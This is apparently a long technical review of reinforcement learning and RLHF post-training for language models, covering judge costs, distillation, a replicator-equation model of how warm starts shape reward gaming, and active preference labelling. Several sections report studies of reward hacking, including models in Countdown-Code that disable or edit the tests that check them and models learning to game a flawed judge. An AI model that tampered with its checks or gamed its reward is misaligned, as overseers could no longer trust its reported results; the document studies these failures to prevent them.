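The number of judge calls grows with the number of reinforcement learning steps. Each step used eight answers to each of 512 prompts, with one call per answer, for a total of 4,096 calls. The 600 steps therefore needed about 2.5 million calls, which would cost about $2,500 at the price estimated earlier for a small commercial model, a tenth of a cent per call.

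Distillation needs no judge, but the teacher must process every answer. At 512 answers per step, 300 steps make 153,600 answers, about as many as 38 steps of reinforcement learning. The Qwen teacher and the training judge each had about 32 billion parameters, so processing an answer should take roughly the same compute in either role. On this estimate, distillation would offset its own compute if it shortened reinforcement learning by about 40 steps. Wang and colleagues did not report the number of steps needed to reach a fixed score, and they say they have not systematically weighed the teacher's compute against the gains.

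Qiao and colleagues measured total compute on their household tasks. With distillation first, the 4-billion-parameter student passed 80% success after 19.6 GPU hours, including the teacher's work, while the other methods needed at least 29.6. The saving depended on the student's size. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the full 100 steps took more GPU hours with distillation than with reinforcement learning throughout. These tasks had automatic success checks, so the figures don't include compute for a language-model judge.

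A developer could also train without a judge. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the student as the teacher and showed it the rubric. Across four models, this improved medical scores by an average of 6.1 percentage points, against 5.9 for GRPO, and science scores by 4.9, against 4.5. GRPO needed about 1.0 million judge calls for the medical data and 1.6 million for science, while self-distillation needed none during training. With a stronger and more expensive judge, GRPO sometimes scored higher. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that a distilled model can still have much to gain from reinforcement learning, which raised their distilled 7-billion-parameter model from 0.582 to 0.673 on HealthBench.

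An external teacher has to suit the student as well as outperform it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation succeeds only when the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student has not already encountered in training. In its experiments with teachers from the student's own family, the student gained no more from a 7-billion-parameter teacher than from a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

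## How preparation changes which behaviours are rewarded

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers that the policy produces. Preparation changes those answers, so it also changes which behaviours a fixed reward reinforces. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, after training with the same judge, one model claimed compliance with the rubric in 75.2% of its answers and another did so in 1.7%. A simple model of reinforcement learning shows how a small difference at the start can grow into such a gap, and why a good warm start doesn't make a flawed reward safe.

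### Probability times advantage

Sort a model's possible answers to a prompt into a few behaviours. Let q_i be the probability of behaviour i, r_i its average reward, and r̄ the average reward over everything the policy writes. Suppose a small training step multiplies each probability by exp(ηr_i), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$q_i' = \frac{q_i\,e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta r_j}} \approx q_i + \eta\, q_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

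The approximation holds for small η, because exp(ηr) is then about 1 + ηr and the denominator is about 1 + ηr̄. To first order, a behaviour's probability therefore changes in proportion to its current probability times its reward minus the mean reward. A behaviour with zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward would have been.

This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theory uses to describe how strategies spread through a population. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) shows that an idealised form of PPO follows this equation when the steps become very small. Real training departs from it in several ways, some of them important.

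### Three kinds of answer

Suppose a judge gives sound answers 1.0 and bland ones 0.4. It mistakenly gives 1.2 to gaming answers, which use phrases the judge overrates but don't help the user. An unprepared model writes 5% sound answers, 90% bland and 5% gaming, so the mean reward is 0.47. The upward push on sound answers is 0.05 × (1.0 − 0.47) = 0.0265. The push on gaming answers is 0.05 × (1.2 − 0.47) = 0.0365, which is about 38% larger.

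Now compare two ways of preparing the model. Clean examples make sound answers common and gaming answers rare. Contaminated examples make both more common.

| Starting point | Sound / bland / gaming | Mean reward | Push on gaming, relative to sound | Highest share of sound answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 5 / 90 / 5 | 0.47 | 138% | 22% |
| Clean preparation | 40 / 59 / 1 | 0.65 | 4% | 89% |
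| Contaminated preparation | 30 / 55 / 15 | 0.70 | 83% | 45% |

The reward for each kind of answer is the same in every row. After clean preparation, nearly all of the upward push goes to sound answers because the policy writes far more of them. The contaminated model has the highest mean reward before reinforcement learning begins, so a developer who chose a warm start by the judge's score would choose it.

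### Preparation delays gaming

The last column of the table depends on what happens over many steps. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, give the solution of the replicator equation for the ratio of two behaviours. In logarithms, it is

$$\ln\frac{q_i(t)}{q_j(t)} = \ln\frac{q_i(0)}{q_j(0)} + t\,(r_i - r_j)$$

Time t is the sum of the step sizes so far. After clean preparation, gaming answers start 40 times rarer than sound ones but score 0.2 higher, so the two become equally common at t = ln(40)/0.2, or about 18. Sound answers peak at 89% at about t = 6.5 and then decline, although the judge's mean score keeps rising. A developer would therefore need an independent test of quality to see the decline and stop near the peak.

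A strong enough KL penalty to the warm start keeps gaming answers rarer than sound ones, however long training runs. The best policy under the penalty is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), which is the same mixture that unpenalised training reaches at t = 1/β. The penalty is therefore strong enough when β exceeds 0.2/ln(40), or about 0.054. At β = 0.1, the best policy produces about 84% sound answers and 16% gaming ones. At β = 0.05, gaming answers are more common. For the unprepared model, where both kinds start at 5%, no value of β keeps gaming answers rarer than sound ones.

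In none of these cases does preparation correct the reward. Gaming still earns 0.2 more, and only a better judge would change that.

Some training methods also remove the protection on purpose. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a strong KL penalty whose reference is periodically reset to the latest policy, so that training can keep improving the policy without taking a large step. This is good advice if the reward is right, but if the reward is flawed, each reset lets the policy drift for another 1/β time units. In the example, with β = 0.1, answers that game the reward would overtake sound ones before the end of the second stage.

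### Where real training departs from the equation

Standard policy gradients differ in that they adjust the scores that determine the probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) explains that their update contains an extra factor of the behaviour's own probability, so rare behaviours rise much more slowly. With this factor, the initial push on gaming after clean preparation is only 0.5% of the push on sound answers. Gaming answers soon fall from 1% to about 0.1%, and they draw level only after roughly 5,400 time units, instead of 18.

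Training can make a rare, high-scoring answer even rarer, which is welcome when the answer is a trick but harmful when it is excellent. Huang and colleagues prove that plain policy gradients can drive the best answer's probability down exponentially while the average reward rises steadily. In their construction, the starting model needs at most 6 draws on average to find the best answer and the gradients are exact, yet training can take exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty to the original model does not prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the policy to improve much. In the same construction, sampling a few answers from the starting model and keeping the best would have worked.

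GRPO departs from the equation in the other direction late in training, because it divides rewards by their spread within the group. In a group of eight with three sound answers, four bland ones and one that games the judge, the gaming answer has an advantage of about +1.4 and each sound answer about +0.8. Once the bland answers have disappeared, a group might contain seven sound answers and one gaming answer. The gaming answer then has an advantage of +2.6 and each sound answer −0.4, even though the judge's error is no larger than before, because that error is now the only source of differences in reward within the group.

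### Preparation that plants the exploit

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, accidentally produced a case close to the contaminated row of the table. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the test. The training reward depended on passing the test and on formatting. A separate check, used only for evaluation, showed whether the solution was right.

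The researchers first ran reinforcement learning directly on eight instruction-tuned models, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including about 1.2%, fewer than 200, in which o4-mini had cheated when it couldn't find an answer.

After this preparation, the models still almost never cheated, but during reinforcement learning the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%. Filtering out examples that failed the test could not have helped, because cheating was a way of passing it. Preparation also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas a smaller model that had discovered cheating during reinforcement learning changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

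Llama 3.1 8B had the same preparation but hardly cheated, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. With more contamination, small models cheated too. In datasets of 2,000 examples, cheating began later when 5% of the examples were contaminated than when 10% or 20% were.

A low initial rate of hacking therefore doesn't guarantee that hacking will stay rare. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the initial rate doesn't reliably predict how soon hacking becomes common, either. They recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and classified answers as correct, hacking or other. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the point where half of all answers were hacks.

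Hacks and correct solutions earned the same reward in these runs, so on any single prompt the replicator equation would leave their ratio unchanged. But the equation treats each prompt separately, and a hack learned on one problem can spread to others, including problems the model can't solve honestly. Deng and colleagues' simulator accounts for this spread. Fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the typical onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model to within about 11%.

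Generating more answers per prompt made hacking start sooner, presumably because a rare hack was more likely to turn up. Four problem orderings that the researchers designed and selected with the simulator delayed the start of hacking by an average of 97% compared with four ordinary orderings, and slightly raised the rate of honest solutions before hacking began.

### Failures that training never samples

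Training is also less likely to penalise a harmful behaviour that preparation has made rare. Suppose a harmful failure occurs once in 1,000 answers before preparation and once in 100,000 afterwards. The modest run described earlier, with 51,200 answers, would contain about 51 examples of the failure without preparation. With preparation, it would have a 60% chance of containing none. In that case, making the sampled answers more likely would still take some probability away from all other answers, but the data would not show that this failure is worse than any other unsampled answer.

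The preparation was still worthwhile. It would reduce failures from 10,000 to 100 over ten million answers to users. But the remaining 100 would be very hard to remove with ordinary on-policy feedback, and a training record with no failures would not show that they were gone.

The danger is greater when a failure is rare on the training prompts but common elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an artificial case by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model to respond as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. After this preparation, the model used each character about half the time.

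The researchers then ran reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training had selected Alice along with her refusals, because no training prompt penalised them. In a version with year labels, training on tasks from 2025 did not help with tasks from 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks did not correct the failures on 2027 tasks. The researchers don't expect natural failures to look like this, but the experiment shows that reward can rise while the model gets worse.

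A narrow warm start can also stop learning altogether. If 98% of a model's answers are bland in the same way, 85% of groups of eight will contain only such answers, and GRPO will have no differences in reward to learn from in those groups. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) includes a derivation for single words when the model is nearly certain of the next one. With two possible words and the same advantage, sampling a word changes its probability less than a thousandth as much when that probability is 99% as when it is 50%.

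### Narrowing, wanted and unwanted

RLHF makes a model's answers more alike. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier findings of a trade-off between alignment quality and diversity, and proposes a bonus for unfamiliar word choices to counter it. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that entropy fell continuously during training.

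In Ye and Benton's *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), policies trained directly on the expert's scores also eventually collapsed into repetitive answers, so a flawed reward isn't the only cause of this.

Much of the narrowing of a model's outputs can happen before reinforcement learning starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

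| Training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning from two teachers) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers from more varied sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning removed little diversity on average, and it restored a little in the Think models. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found that SFT narrows what models write. They attribute this to models neglecting rare patterns in the training data and forgetting earlier knowledge. The RL-Zero models were diverse but much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

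Some of that lost diversity consisted of mistakes. Training is meant to replace bland answers with sound ones, as in the three-behaviour example, and this may make a model's output more uniform. It does harm when it reduces several equally sound ways of answering to one. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a narrowing of correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests, where most of the lost variety had been in errors.

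Creative writing has no such check, because answers are not simply right or wrong. A judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but their stories were 63% less diverse. That loss of diversity matters more to a user who wants many stories than to one who wants a single story.

Maximising reward does not encourage a model to keep producing different answers that are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this loss of variety to the objective itself, so a KL penalty counteracts the loss without removing its cause. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under plain policy gradients, if two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common keeps becoming more common relative to the other. The best policy under a KL penalty preserves their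 original ratio. The penalty can therefore protect variety that the warm start still has, but it cannot restore what SFT has already removed.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Some researchers have concluded that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, since it works on sampled answers. The usual evidence is pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential study, known as Limit-of-RLVR, in which reinforcement learning often raised pass@1 but did not raise pass@k for large k, and sometimes lowered it.

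Later experiments have found the same pattern on a small scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The model from before training solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 64 attempts. That test had only 30 problems, so each problem was worth more than 3 percentage points.

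Preparing a model with SFT may limit what reinforcement learning can add. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Its hypothesis is that SFT had already shown other models correct solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning had little left to discover. This fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that SFT removes much more diversity than reinforcement learning does.

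Other replies concern how the model is trained. A problem that the model never solves provides no successful answer to reinforce, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues for a curriculum that makes such problems reachable. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that rewarding each step can take a policy beyond what its base model could do. The base model then needs only a reasonable chance of writing the next correct step after a partly correct answer, rather than of completing the whole answer. Even *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, though it improved formatting more.

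The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the test allows. A solution that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 6% chance of appearing in a test with 64. If reinforcement learning made that solution common, it would usually look like a new ability on that test, even though the base model could already find it. Most of these experiments also used small models and mathematics problems, so they don't settle what a frontier model can discover through long training. On either view, when the reward depends only on the final answer, training requires sampling until the first success appears, unless success on easier problems carries over.

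## Choosing which answers to ask people about

The earlier budget assumed that 1,000 well-chosen comparisons could train a reward model as well as 4,000 ordinary ones. Active learning is meant to achieve this by using a model's uncertainty to decide which examples to label.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match what standard RLHF achieved with 200,000. They estimate that earlier methods reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

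### Four ways to collect labels

Training started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through SFT but not RLHF. The training set had 200,000 prompts on writing, coding, mathematics and other common uses. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the training algorithm sent two of the policy's answers to a simulated rater.

The simulator was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real people's choices. It scored both answers, used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the scores into the probability of choosing each one, and picked at random according to those probabilities, so it sometimes chose the lower-scoring answer, as a person might.

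| Method | Who writes the answers | When training happens | Which pair the simulator judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The SFT model | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random answers |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Every 25,600 labels, from scratch | Two random answers |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 labels | The most informative two out of 16 |

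Asghari and colleagues measured progress by win rate, the simulator's average probability of preferring the trained model's answer to the SFT model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. Periodic training improves on offline training because its labels are fresher, but every round repeats all the earlier training. The online methods avoid this repetition by making small updates to the existing reward model and policy.

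The reward model was important. When the researchers updated the policy directly from the choices, without one, their best result was somewhat better than offline RLHF but well below their online method.

### The affirmative nudge

In earlier online methods, the win rate tended to rise for a while and then collapse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave up some of the improvement. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that trains the policy:

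$$\text{signal for } y = p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

Here p is the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer y to y′. A positive signal makes the language model more likely to produce y, and a negative one makes it less likely. Each pair enters training twice, once in each order. If p is 0.8, the better answer would normally get a signal of +0.3 and the worse one −0.3. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, they get +0.35 and −0.25.

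The nudge may help because Asghari and colleagues sampled each token from only the five most probable ones. In the textbook version of the algorithm, adding a constant to every signal leaves the average update unchanged, because a policy can't make all its answers more likely at once. With the restricted sampling, the nudge favours those five tokens over all others, which may stop probability from drifting toward text that the policy never samples and nobody judges. This is only a possible explanation, since the experiment doesn't show why the nudge works.

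The drift penalty is also unusual because it pulls the policy toward a moving average of its own recent weights instead of toward the SFT model. The policy can therefore gradually move far from its starting point, as it can with the periodic resets discussed earlier.

### Finding an informative pair

A predicted preference of 50% can mean that people are evenly split, or that the reward model has too little data to predict which answer they prefer. A new label is much more useful in the second case, where the uncertainty is called epistemic.

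Asghari and colleagues measured the reward model's uncertainty by attaching an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks to it. Each one adds together the outputs of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Training adjusts the trainable part until the sum fits the labels. Where there are no labels, nothing cancels out the random part, so the 100 scores differ. This design is a kind of epistemic neural network, and it made the reward model less than 5% larger. A separate network provides the scores that train the policy.

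The 16 answers to a prompt form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. The algorithm submits the pair whose predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'} \; \operatorname{Var}_Z\big[\,p(y \succ y' \mid x, Z)\,\big]$$

where Z is the number of the ensemble member. Suppose there were only three members. If they predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for one pair, the variance is 0. If they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another, the variance is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²)/3, or about 0.107. Both averages are 0.5, so a rule that looked only at the average would treat the pairs alike.

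In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead recommends asking about near-ties, meaning pairs with a small difference in reward, because they are the most ambiguous. The two approaches overlap. If the members' estimates of the reward difference Δ vary only a little, then

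$$\operatorname{Var}[p] \approx \big(p(1-p)\big)^2 \operatorname{Var}[\Delta]$$

The factor in front is 0.0625 when p is 0.5 and 0.0081 when p is 0.9. For the same uncertainty about Δ, the variance rule therefore scores a near-tie almost eight times as high as a pair with p = 0.9. It skips near-ties only when the ensemble members already agree that they are ties.

Some of the same researchers had used an epistemic neural network in an earlier study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024). They chose pairs of answers by double Thompson sampling, which draws two sets of plausible rewards at random and takes the highest-scoring answer under each. They trained only the reward model and left the language model fixed.

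The variance rule can choose only from answers that the policy has already written, whereas XPO is designed to make the policy write unfamiliar ones. The variance rule therefore still needs a good warm start. In the earlier example, pre-alignment raised a behaviour's frequency from 0.5% to 20%, which would raise the chance that a set of 16 answers includes it from 8% to 97%.

### Measured and projected gains

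The whole method produced the measured gain of a little more than tenfold. Periodic and ordinary online training also did much better than offline RLHF, so some of the gain comes from fresher answers and the nudge, and the rest from choosing the pairs.

Asghari and colleagues also project a gain of 1,000 times, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

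$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The constants a and b differ between methods, and the paper doesn't give their values. With a larger b, the share of lost comparisons, 1 − w, falls faster as labels accumulate. If the curves are right, the gain grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₀ − 1), where b₁ and b₀ are the values of b for information-directed training and offline RLHF.

The gain grows from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million only if b₁ is about 2.2 times b₀. The projection is sensitive to this ratio. A ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 1.5 would give about 70.

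The thousandfold figure also requires the offline curve to hold for up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts. The formula assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If information-directed training levelled off at a lower win rate, the gain could stop growing or shrink. A review in The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* accepts the improvement within the simulator but urges similar caution about the thousandfold figure.

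### One simulator for training and grading

The experiment used the same simulator, rather than people, to provide the training labels and grade the final answers. A higher win rate could therefore reflect better answers or answers that exploit the simulator's mistakes. A method that learns the simulator's preferences faster may also learn those mistakes faster.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that a win rate scored by a reward model can rise even as the answers become useless. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with online DPO, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as both judge and grader. Its average answer length fell from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to over 70%.

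Nothing that extreme seems to have happened at DeepMind, where the simulator was much stronger. The published examples are coherent, and in one of them the information-directed model correctly solves a mathematics problem that the offline model gets wrong. But a milder fault, such as a style the simulator overrates, would still count as progress. Having another judge compare the finished models would have been an easy way to check for this.

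Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator's choices are complex enough for the results to carry over to people, because the simulator is much larger than Gemma. However, its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and real people's may not. Every reward model in the experiment assumes this formula, so the simulator is easier to learn from in this respect.

People also take longer to reply. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and the method updates both models between rounds. This would take 13 days of continuous work if people returned each batch in an hour, and six years if they returned one batch a week. Periodic training collects 25,600 labels per round, which suits vendors' delivery schedules much better.

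Asghari and colleagues say they didn't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the result, so other developers can't easily check it. They developed all four methods by trial and error, which costs little when a simulator supplies the labels. With human raters, each new trial of an online method would need new labels, because its questions depend on the answers the policy has generated.

### Does choosing questions cost more than it saves?

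For every label, the information-directed method generates 16 answers, plus another 16 to a fresh prompt used only to train the policy. Offline RLHF generates two answers for the comparison and about two more during policy training. The table uses the earlier prices to show the costs of the two methods at the point where they perform equally well.

| | Offline | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|
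| Labels | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Answers per label | 4 | 32 |
| Answers generated | 800,000 ($160) | 640,000 ($128) |
| Total with human labels at $1 | $200,160 | $20,128 |
| Total with AI labels at $0.01 | $2,160 | $328 |

The method generates eight times as many answers per label but fewer in total, because it needs far fewer labels. It also stays cheaper when an AI supplies the labels, unlike the screening plan in the earlier budget, which required paying a judge to score every candidate answer. Here the ensemble scores them. The table excludes the computation for the reward models and for updating the policy.

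A developer can also choose prompts before generating any answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. They reduced total computation to about a third for three models of up to 8 billion parameters, with no loss in training quality.

### Half the labels with active-query DPO

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses a simpler measure of uncertainty, the difference between two answers' DPO rewards. In its method, ADPO, people label a pair of answers only if this difference is small. With the paper's threshold of 1.5, they label pairs for which the model's predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is between 18% and 82%. For other pairs, the model trains on its own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

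A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 62,000 existing pairs of answers, so the data was off-policy. The scores are averages over six public benchmarks.

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Active queries without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

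ADPO's average score was slightly higher than DPO's, with about half the labels. But DPO had almost reached its final score after 35,700 labels, so stopping early would have saved nearly as many labels. Without pseudo-labels, choosing the pairs by uncertainty was no better than stopping early. ADPO's higher average also depends on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks together, ADPO scored slightly lower than DPO.

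Because ADPO makes only one prediction per pair, it can't distinguish a known tie from a lack of data. It would request labels for both pairs in the three-member example.

### The most uncertain pair is not always the best one

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) that the best way to choose a pair of answers depended on whether the pair would be used to train a policy or a reward model. They generated answers to each prompt with 30 different open models, used an ensemble to estimate rewards and their uncertainty, and had a language model label the chosen pairs. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement in average benchmark score.

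| How the pair was chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One high and one low reward, from random draws | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The most uncertain pairs trained the reward model about as well as random pairs did, with a difference below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. They were clearly worse than random pairs for DPO. Pairs with a large predicted difference gave DPO a clearer contrast to learn from, and a policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of them outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

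This may help explain why the variance rule works in DeepMind's method. The reward model learns from the uncertain pair, but the policy also trains on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The algorithm can therefore select an informative pair for people to compare without relying on that pair alone to improve the policy.

Oh and colleagues tested a method that selects prompts with varied answers, then chooses the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in reward. It didn't help a 7-billion-parameter policy. With GPT-5 as the judge, the policy won 49.0% of comparisons with its SFT version, against 54.7% with randomly chosen pairs. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random selection. The method's main benefit was preventing some collapses in a 2-billion-parameter model.

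All their answers came from the policy being trained. One policy's answers probably differ less in quality than those of 30 models, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, also found only a small gain with a policy's own answers. Choosing a varied set of examples for an expert model to label raised scores on a general knowledge test by 0.34 to 0.6 percentage points over choosing at random.

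### Buying the answers to mathematics problems

When a program can check answers, a label is the correct solution to a problem, and people may have to write it. A developer can instead treat the policy's most common answer as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that this works at first, but training then reinforces the policy's wrong answers, which makes its most common answer less reliable, and performance collapses.

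Their method, CARE, buys correct solutions for only some problems. To decide which ones, it estimates how much the solution would change the GRPO advantages. If A holds the advantages computed with the correct solution and Ã those computed with the most common answer, the gap is

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

Suppose five of eight answers agree on a number. If that number is wrong and the other three answers are right, the correct solution reverses every advantage, and s is 5.7. If all eight are wrong, the correct solution sets every advantage to zero, and s is 2.8. If the five are right, s is zero and there is no reason to pay for the solution.

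The developer can't compute s before buying the solution, so CARE trains two small classifiers to predict it from the answers' lengths, how much they agree, and the model's internal activations. CARE then keeps the most common answer for problems where that answer looks reliable, buys solutions for those where the expected gap is largest, and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

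| Correct solutions used | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
| All | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

The largest model came within a point of full labelling with 20% of the solutions labelled, while the 4-billion-parameter model stayed about four points behind. The smallest model matched full labelling with 40% of the solutions labelled.

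The comparison with random choice makes CARE's selection look more valuable than it is. The runs with randomly chosen labels also trained on the policy's most common answer to each unlabelled problem, and many of these pseudo-labels were wrong. Those runs improved when Wang and colleagues left the unlabelled problems out, so part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding bad pseudo-labels. CARE also has to generate a full group of answers to every problem before choosing which solutions to request, so it reduces the number of labels needed but not the number of rollouts.

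## Replacing most expert judgements with an updated reward model

Choosing good questions reduces the number of labels needed, but each label still records only the expert's verdict. An expert who reads a story closely enough to judge it can also explain what is wrong with it, and a reward model may learn more from the explanation than from the verdict. Ye and Benton tested this idea on tasks where no program can check an answer and few people are qualified to judge one. In one experiment, they used up to 20 times fewer expert judgements than direct training and kept about 80% of the improvement.

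### Train, stop, ask, update

A reward model, called the proxy, scores all the answers used in training. The expert sees only a small share of them. Training repeats four steps:

1. Train the policy against the proxy's scores, stopping at the point of over-optimisation.
2. Sample fresh answers from the current policy, and have the expert criticise and score them.
3. Use the criticism to update the proxy.
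4. Continue training the policy against the updated proxy.

Suppose the policy writes a story that ends by stating its moral. The proxy gives it 80 out of 100, while the expert gives it 46 and objects to the ending. The proxy can learn from the expert's score only that this story deserved a lower one, but it can learn from the criticism to mark down other stories that end the same way. The policy has probably begun to write such stories because the proxy rewarded them.

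### Two tasks and a stand-in expert

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, wrote 1,000-word stories on short suggested topics. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for a research project on AI alignment and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Training used 500 prompts for stories and about 300 for plans. In both tasks, the proxy started as a copy of the policy model.

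In place of human experts, Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the plans. Each wrote a detailed critique before giving a score from 0 to 100. Both were much stronger than the policies, to imitate experts training a model still less skilled than themselves. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

For comparison, Ye and Benton also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. This training took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements, and their ratios for the story task imply about 150,000. If a person needed half an hour to criticise a story, 150,000 judgements would take 75,000 hours. Even a twentieth of that would take one person about two years of full-time work.

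### Performance gap recovered

They measured each method by the share of this improvement that it achieved, called the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{J - J_0}{J_{\max} - J_0}$$

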